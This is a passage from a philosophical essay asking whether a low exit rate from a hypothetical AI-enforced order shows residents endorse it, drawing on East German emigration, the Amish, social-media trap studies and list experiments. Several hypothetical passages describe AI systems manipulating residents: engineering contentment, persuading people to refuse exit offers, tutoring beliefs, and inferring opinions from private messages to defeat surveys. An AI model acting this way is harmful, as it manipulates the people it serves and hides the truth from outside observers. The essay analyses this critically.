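Outsiders would struggle to find out which of these methods, if any, an AI-enforced order had used on its residents. They could more easily count the people who left. In the invented country, one resident in a thousand leaves each year, and a defender of the order wants to infer that the others endorse it. To endorse the order here means to approve of its rule for reasons the order has not manufactured. Endorsement requires less than consent, so a defender who can't infer endorsement from the exit rate can hardly infer consent from it.

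### How strongly the figure supports endorsement

An observation supports a hypothesis only if we would be less likely to make it were the hypothesis false. Suppose a medical test comes out positive for 95 per cent of people who have a disease. If it also comes out positive for 90 per cent of healthy people, a patient learns almost nothing from a positive result. Statisticians express this comparison as a likelihood ratio, which for the exit rate is

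P(low exit if residents endorse the order) ÷ P(low exit if they do not)

where P stands for probability. We start with the odds we would have given on endorsement before seeing the exit rate, and multiply them by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose we begin with even odds that most residents endorse the order. If they do, the probability of a low exit rate is 0.95. If they don't, the probability depends on other conditions in the country.

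| If most residents do not endorse the order and | Probability of low exit | Likelihood ratio | Resulting probability of endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaving is cheap | 0.10 | 9.5 | about 90% |
| leaving is costly | 0.90 | 1.06 | about 51% |
| leaving is cheap, but the order has engineered contentment | 0.93 | 1.02 | about 51% |

When leaving is easy, for example, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 9.5, so even odds become 9.5 to 1, a probability of about 90 per cent (9.5 ÷ 10.5). When leaving is hard, nearly everyone stays in either case, so the exit rate changes the probability by about one percentage point.

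The defender therefore has a good reason to insist that the border is open and the fares are free. If discontented residents would leave, a low exit rate is strong evidence. But easy exit rules out only one rival explanation, that discontented people stay because leaving is too hard. If the order has made people content by shaping what they want or believe, they will stay however easy it is to leave, which returns us to the earlier figure of 51 per cent.

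An observer would not normally know whether the order had engineered contentment. Suppose leaving is easy, and she thinks there is a one in ten chance that an order without endorsement would have engineered it. The chance of low exit without endorsement is then 0.1 × 0.93 + 0.9 × 0.10, or about 0.18, and she should be about 84 per cent confident of endorsement. If she instead puts the chance of engineered contentment at one in two, she should be about 65 per cent confident. Two people who agree about the border and the exit rate can reasonably differ this much in their confidence because they disagree about what the rulers are able and willing to do.

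Thirty years of low exit provide less than thirty times as much evidence as one year, because whatever kept people in last year will probably keep them in this year. Multiplying the ratio for costly exit by itself thirty times would raise the probability of endorsement from 51 to about 84 per cent, but that would be correct only if each year were independent of the others. For the same reason, the defender can't count the 9,990,000 people who stay as millions of separate pieces of evidence. If one cause keeps them all in the country, adding more of them strengthens the case very little.

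### East Germany with and without the Wall

East Germany's exit rate fell when its government made leaving harder. This is only an analogy for an AI-enforced order, because people ran East Germany and guarded its border. *East-West German Immigration Statistics (1962–1990)*, from German History in Documents and Images, gives West German counts of arrivals from the East. In 1960, when people could still cross into West Berlin fairly easily, 199,188 came. The East German government began building the Berlin Wall in August 1961, and in 1962, 21,365 came.

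In a country of roughly 17 million people, the exit rate had fallen from about twelve in a thousand to a little over one in a thousand, which is close to the rate in the invented country. By 1983 it was lower still, with 11,343 departures. Leaving had become extremely dangerous, so few people would conclude from the decline that East Germans had come to endorse their government. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Statistics on East German Resettlers, Refugees, and Escapees (1961–1990)*, accounts differ but put deaths at fewer than 200 at the Wall and around 1,100 at the inner-German border.

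In May 1989 Hungary began to take down the barriers on its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left that summer, many through neighbouring countries. By the end of the year 343,854 had left, about thirty times as many as in 1983. Some may have lost patience with the government only recently, but the speed of the rise suggests that many had wanted to leave for years and had been waiting for a chance. Until they left, exit statistics counted them among those who stayed.

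A low annual exit rate can add up to a large loss over time, as it did in East Germany before the Wall. About 2.7 million people moved west between 1949 and 1961, but in 1960 a defender of the government could have pointed out that nearly 99 in every 100 people had stayed that year, even though leaving was comparatively easy. At the invented country's rate, a country of 17 million would have lost only about 220,000 people in the same period. The invented order does well on this comparison, provided that its border is as open as Berlin's was.

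A government can also raise or lower the rate by deciding who may leave. Departures from East Germany rose from 11,343 in 1983 to 40,974 in 1984. Most of the increase came from people who left with official permission, whose number rose from 7,729 to 34,982. The number who broke through the border fortifications fell from 228 to 192. So the increase reflected a decision by officials and does not show whether people had become unhappier.

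Officials had a reason to be generous, because emigration helped them get rid of critics. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, a study of East Germany, calls this a "targeted safety valve", in which the regime lets opponents leave but keeps the people it needs for the economy or security. If an AI-enforced order spent ten years letting every opponent leave, its exit rate would then fall and its approval ratings would rise even if nobody had changed their mind, because the people most likely to leave or complain would already be abroad.

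Even the number of exits depends on who records it. East Germany's figure for 1989 is 203,116, about 140,000 below West Germany's. The error does not always favour the government, since in 1956 East Germany recorded more departures than West Germany recorded arrivals. But observers could compare the figures only because West Germany kept its own records. If emigrants from an AI-enforced order scattered across many countries, outsiders might have to rely on the order's own figures.

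Some of the East Germans who stayed in 1989 did as much to end the regime as those who left. Hirschman's earlier work treated leaving and protesting mainly as alternatives, but his *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* describes how mass flight and growing demonstrations combined to bring the government down. Using the exit rate to measure consent would count that autumn's demonstrators as consenting to the government they marched against, because they had not left.

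### The Amish and their years of choice

The Amish, a Christian community in North America, give their young people much of what East Germany denied its citizens. Mazie (2005), in *Consenting Adults?*, describes *rumspringa*. At sixteen, Amish children become free of the church's rules and have a year or more to "run around" with cars, electricity, alcohol and rock music before they decide whether to accept baptism and join the church. Mazie observes that their consent must be express, not tacit. He adapts Locke's remark that a child is born a subject of no government, saying that an Amish youth is born a member of no church.

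Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts the share of Amish children who join the church as young adults at 85 per cent or more. Up to 15 per cent therefore decline, while the invented country, losing one person in a thousand a year, would lose only about 4 per cent of a generation over forty years. Even so, the Amish figure is better evidence of acceptance, because it comes from people who knew they were deciding, had time to decide, and had tried the alternative.

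How much better depends on what young people would do if they did not endorse the Amish way of life. A nineteen-year-old whose parents, friends and working skills are all Amish has a lot to lose by refusing baptism, so some probably join without much conviction. But an interview published on Penn State's website reports that people who leave tend to stay close to Amish populations. This suggests that many of them keep part of what they might have expected to lose, but also that they value it highly.

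According to the same interview, the researchers could find only 154 outsiders who had joined the Amish over the past seventy or eighty years, or about two a year, although the Amish do not turn people away. If 85 per cent of those raised in the community choose it and almost nobody else does, upbringing must explain much of the difference. The retention rate is therefore not proof that the way of life persuades people on its merits.

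Growing up in a society doesn't necessarily mean being manipulated into liking it. Outsiders also have to learn many unfamiliar customs, so joining is much harder for them than for someone who grew up with those customs. Few foreigners move to a remote Norwegian village, but we don't infer that the villagers have been tricked into liking it.

Mazie uses the Amish to criticise both sides of a debate about minority groups whose customs conflict with liberal values. He thinks liberals who would tolerate such groups greatly underestimate what a meaningful right to leave requires. He also thinks those who would reform the groups for the sake of their members' autonomy fail to see how much intervention a meaningful right to leave would take. He concludes that the chance to leave is a deeply flawed test of how a state should treat these groups.

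The invented order could copy *rumspringa* by sending every eighteen-year-old abroad for a year with an income and a guaranteed right to come back or stay away. If nearly all of them came back, the defender would have a much better argument than an open border gives him. But they would have grown up in the order's schools, and one year abroad might not undo what they had learned in them.

A growing population would not help the defender either, because a population can grow without attracting many outsiders. The number of Amish rose 32 per cent, from about 318,390 in 2017 to about 421,200 in June 2026. Elizabethtown College attributes this almost entirely to large families and high retention.

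### Staying because everyone else stays

Each resident's decision may also depend on what the others do. People use a social network partly because their friends use it, and they may keep using it long after most of them wish it would disappear. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested whether this happens on TikTok and Instagram in a study of more than 1,000 students at American colleges.

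The researchers first asked active users how much they would want to be paid to give up their own account for four weeks while everyone else kept using the platform. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, and about nine in ten users wanted some payment. On these answers alone, an economist would conclude that the platforms make these students better off.

Bursztyn and colleagues then asked about a plan to deactivate the accounts of *all* participating students at the university, including the respondent's own. The average active user would have demanded money to quit alone, but would have paid $24 for everyone to be taken off TikTok together and $6 for Instagram. Sixty per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users were willing to pay something.

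The students had reason to answer truthfully, because their answers could affect whether they received a real offer. The researchers promised to carry out the joint deactivation if they could recruit two thirds of the students at a university, and respondents to the Instagram survey thought, on average, that there was about a 45 per cent chance of this. To check that students were not generally hostile to technology, Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with map applications, which people can enjoy without caring who else has them. In that experiment, the average user wanted to keep the product.

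*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a third of TikTok users say they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, although 60 per cent would have paid for a month without it on campus. For Instagram, 57 per cent say they would prefer a world without it, and 46 per cent would have paid for the month. These answers need not conflict, because a month's break is different from abolition, but the size of the trap is uncertain. The sample is also selective, since only about half of those who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study.

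The researchers asked users why they stayed on platforms that they wanted to see deactivated. The most common answer was fear of missing out, which 40 per cent of the TikTok users and 76 per cent of the Instagram users gave as their main reason.

A country could hold its people in the same way. Suppose every resident of a town rates life there at 50, and would rate life abroad at 70 if her friends came too but at 40 if she went alone. The government offers each of them a free ticket, and nobody takes it. The test of individual departure would show that residents can leave cheaply and prefer to stay. Yet they would all be better off if they left together, even though nobody leaves, and they might all know this.

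A low exit rate can therefore be likely even when residents do not endorse the order, the border is open and travel is free. Offering a whole street or extended family the chance to leave would reveal more than making the same offer to one person, because what a person has to go to depends on who goes with her. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found a related effect in a study of a proposed American ban on TikTok. People valued other social apps substantially more if everyone was going to leave TikTok at once than if they were leaving it alone.

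Companies can make such a trap worse on purpose. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a producer gains customers by making life worse for people who don't buy its product, and they cite the green bubbles that iPhones use for messages from Android phones. An AI-enforced order might similarly make calls from emigrants slow and unreliable. Each resident could leave without paying a fine, but would expect to lose touch with everyone who stayed.

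Wishing that a platform did not exist is still different from rejecting a government. No one on TikTok claims a right to be obeyed, and a student who would like Instagram to vanish may have no complaint about how its owners run it. The experiment refutes a narrower inference, that if nearly everyone stays with something, nearly everyone must be glad it exists.

### Asking people what they think

A survey measures support for a government more directly than a count of emigrants does, but people may not trust an interviewer enough to say they oppose a ruling party that could punish them. In China, surveys that ask people directly routinely find that over 90 per cent support the government, and this figure may be too high for that reason.

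Researchers have tried to get round this with list experiments. They divide respondents at random into two groups and show one group a list of, say, three public figures. The other group sees the same three and the country's ruler. Each person reports only *how many* of the figures she supports, without naming them. If the second group's average is higher by 0.7, we can estimate that 70 per cent of people support the ruler, although most respondents have not revealed their own opinion. (The exceptions are people who see the longer list and support all four figures or none of them, since an answer of four or zero gives them away.)

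Carter, Carter and Schick, in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, used this method to measure support for the Chinese Communist Party. When they asked directly, they too found approval above 90 per cent, but in the list experiments support was between 50 and 70 per cent. They conclude that citizens hide their opposition for fear of repression, and they regard even the lower figures as an upper bound on support.

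Other studies in China have found smaller gaps. Wenfang Tang's list experiment in a 2012–13 national survey found only four percentage points more distrust than direct questions had, according to *Making the List*. Hickel's blog post *Support for government in China* compares several of these studies and reports later estimates of 62 to 77 per cent for trust in or support for the national government or its leaders. Most of the later studies find that direct questions exaggerate support, but they also find that a majority supports the government.

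The first results from Russia were different. In *Is Putin's popularity real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) ran list experiments in early 2015 and estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80 per cent. That was within ten points of the support people expressed when asked directly, so there seemed to be little hidden opposition.

When the same researchers repeated the exercise between late 2020 and mid-2022, Putin appeared to be 10 to 20 points less popular than opinion polls suggested. But Gehlbach, Frye and colleagues warn in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* that the method itself may produce estimates that are too low. They had tested it on support for Fidel Castro, which few Russians would have any reason to lie about. According to a memo from PONARS Eurasia, an academic network, one list contained the leaders of Belarus and Germany, Nelson Mandela and, for half the respondents,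 Castro. The list method put support for Castro nine points lower than direct questioning did.

An error of that size would explain most or all of the gap in Russia in 2015. It would not by itself explain a gap of 20 to 40 points in China, although the error could be different in another country and with another list. So there is reasonable evidence that many Chinese people conceal opposition, but weaker evidence about how many.

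Suppose a survey could overcome these problems and everyone in the invented country answered honestly. It would then reveal much the same thing as easy exit would, since anyone staying only because leaving was difficult would say so. But people whose contentment the order had engineered would honestly report that they were content. In the calculation, an honest survey lowers the 0.90 for difficult exit but barely changes the 0.93 for engineered contentment. Adding a good survey to an open border would therefore help much less than one might expect, because both detect hidden discontent and neither shows where real contentment came from.

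Sincere support can also be shallow. PONARS Eurasia's *Why we should be confident that Putin is genuinely popular in Russia* notes that Putin's supporters might stay loyal through anything or might desert him "at the slightest provocation". A list experiment cannot show which is true.

A list experiment would be difficult to run where AI systems handled most conversations. The method protects people by making it hard to infer one person's opinion from her answer. A system that had read a resident's messages for twenty years might be able to infer her opinion without her answer. If she knew that, she would have no more reason to be frank when asked how many items on a list she agreed with than when asked for her opinion directly.

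### Tests that could separate the explanations

No one has tried to distinguish endorsement from other reasons for staying in an AI-enforced order, so the tests that follow are proposals. Each relies on evidence that would be likely if residents endorsed the order and unlikely if they stayed for some other reason.

The simplest test is to make leaving easier and see whether more people leave. Hungary did this for East Germans when it opened its border with Austria in 1989, though not as an experiment. An experimenter could choose residents at random and offer them a fare, a job abroad, continued medical treatment and the right to return, much as economists offered bus fares in Bangladesh. Some of the offers should go to whole families or neighbourhoods, because some people would leave only if others did. If one in five accepted, the old exit rate would have greatly understated how many people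 were willing to leave. If only one in a thousand did, we could largely rule out the difficulty of leaving as the reason the rate was low.

To get a low exit rate, a political order could let its critics leave the year before the offer. It could also spread a rumour that the offer was a test of loyalty, so that discontented residents would be the most careful to refuse it. Or it could leave the offer unchanged and have a familiar AI system talk to each recipient on the evening it arrived. This last method would be hard to detect, because a resident might sincerely believe she had thought it over and decided for herself.

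People who chose the order after living elsewhere would give better evidence of consent than those born in it. Hume thought that an informed foreigner who settles in a country gives the truest tacit consent. East Germany's own figures show about 580,000 people moving there from the West between 1951 and 1961, roughly one for every four who went the other way. The figures do not show how many were returning to places they had left, or how many came because of a parent or spouse.

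Arrivals also fell after the Wall went up, from 42,479 in 1960 to 13,080 in 1962. One plausible reason is that people are less willing to enter a country when they doubt they can leave. A large inflow into a country that people could freely leave would therefore be quite good evidence that it had something to offer.

People might settle in a very rich order for its free houses and excellent hospitals, without caring who governed it. To find out whether they endorsed its rule, we would have to compare it with a country that was equally rich but ruled differently. The order could make that comparison impossible by becoming richer than every other country, or by admitting only applicants whom its systems predicted would be loyal.

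Returners are similarly useful because they know both places. The relevant figure is the share of all emigrants who go back when they could comfortably stay away. Interviewing only returners would be misleading because it would leave out those who preferred life abroad. Even an accurate count would be ambiguous, because the order could bring people back without threats if it had taught them no skill that foreigners wanted, or if its AI companions kept talking to emigrants every night and reminding them of home.

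The most useful of these comparisons for detecting engineered contentment is between people who have had more and less exposure to the order's persuasion. Suppose the order introduced AI tutors in the north ten years before the south. If southerners who grew up without the tutors approve of the order about as much as northerners do, the tutors are probably not the reason for the approval. If approval is far higher in the north and nothing else distinguishes the regions, the tutors probably explain the difference. Comparing old and young people would be weaker evidence, because they differ in many other ways, including how much they would lose by moving.

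The order could prevent this test without falsifying anything, by introducing the tutors everywhere on the same day. After two generations, no unexposed residents would be left for comparison, and foreigners would be too different to take their place.

Observers might also watch how approval responds to events. People who endorse a government for good reasons should think less of it if it starts to treat them badly. If neither the exit rate nor what residents said changed after a court scandal or a failed harvest, we would suspect that residents would be content with almost any rulers. But we could not run this test on a government that never failed, and we could not tell such a government from one that hid its failures.

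A last invented calculation shows how much these countermeasures matter. In the case where exit is easy and the only rival explanation is engineered contentment, the probability of endorsement is 51 per cent. We might then find that less exposed residents approve of the order as much as the others do. If this finding has a probability of 0.8 under endorsement and 0.2 under engineering, the probability of endorsement rises to about 80 per cent. If the order could arrange the same finding, so that the finding had a probability of 0.7 under engineering, the probability of endorsement would rise only to about 54 per cent.

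The more control an order has over the evidence, the less a favourable result, such as a low exit rate, counts in its favour. A high exit rate still counts against it as much as before, because no order trying to look popular would arrange for a fifth of its people to accept a ticket abroad. This is hard on an innocent order, which might have exactly the support it claims and be unable to prove it.

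Such an order could strengthen its case by giving up some of that control. It could let foreign researchers choose the sample, make the offers and talk to residents without its AI systems present, and it could leave some districts without AI tutors for a generation. These concessions would have drawbacks, especially if the tutors were good for children. They would also have to be difficult to reverse, since an order that could take back control whenever it disliked a result would not really have given it up.

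### Endorsement without consent

Suppose the order passes every test, and we become certain that all ten million residents endorse it for good reasons. Hume considers a similar case, the Revolution of 1688. He has no doubt that most of the ten million people it affected "acquiesced willingly", but he asks, "was the matter left, in the least, to their choice?" (15). The new government would have punished anyone who refused to submit, so in his view their willingness did not make the settlement their decision.

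The residents' approval might also have no effect on how they are governed. Imagine two countries in which everyone endorses the government. In the first, the rulers asked the residents whether to hand enforcement to AI systems, and would have dropped the plan if they had said no. In the second, the rulers went ahead without asking, and the systems would have enforced the same laws even if the residents had detested them. Opinion surveys and exit rates would be the same in both countries, but only the first country's residents authorised anything. The others had only the attitude of approval, which Simmons distinguished from the act of consenting.

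Valid consent also differs from endorsement because it can bind a person after she changes her mind, which is much of the point of asking people to agree. Suppose a resident has endorsed the order all her life and then stops. A defender who relied on her endorsement has to accept that his argument no longer applies to her. If he says that she must still obey because she consented, he has to identify something she did before she changed her mind by which she agreed to be bound.
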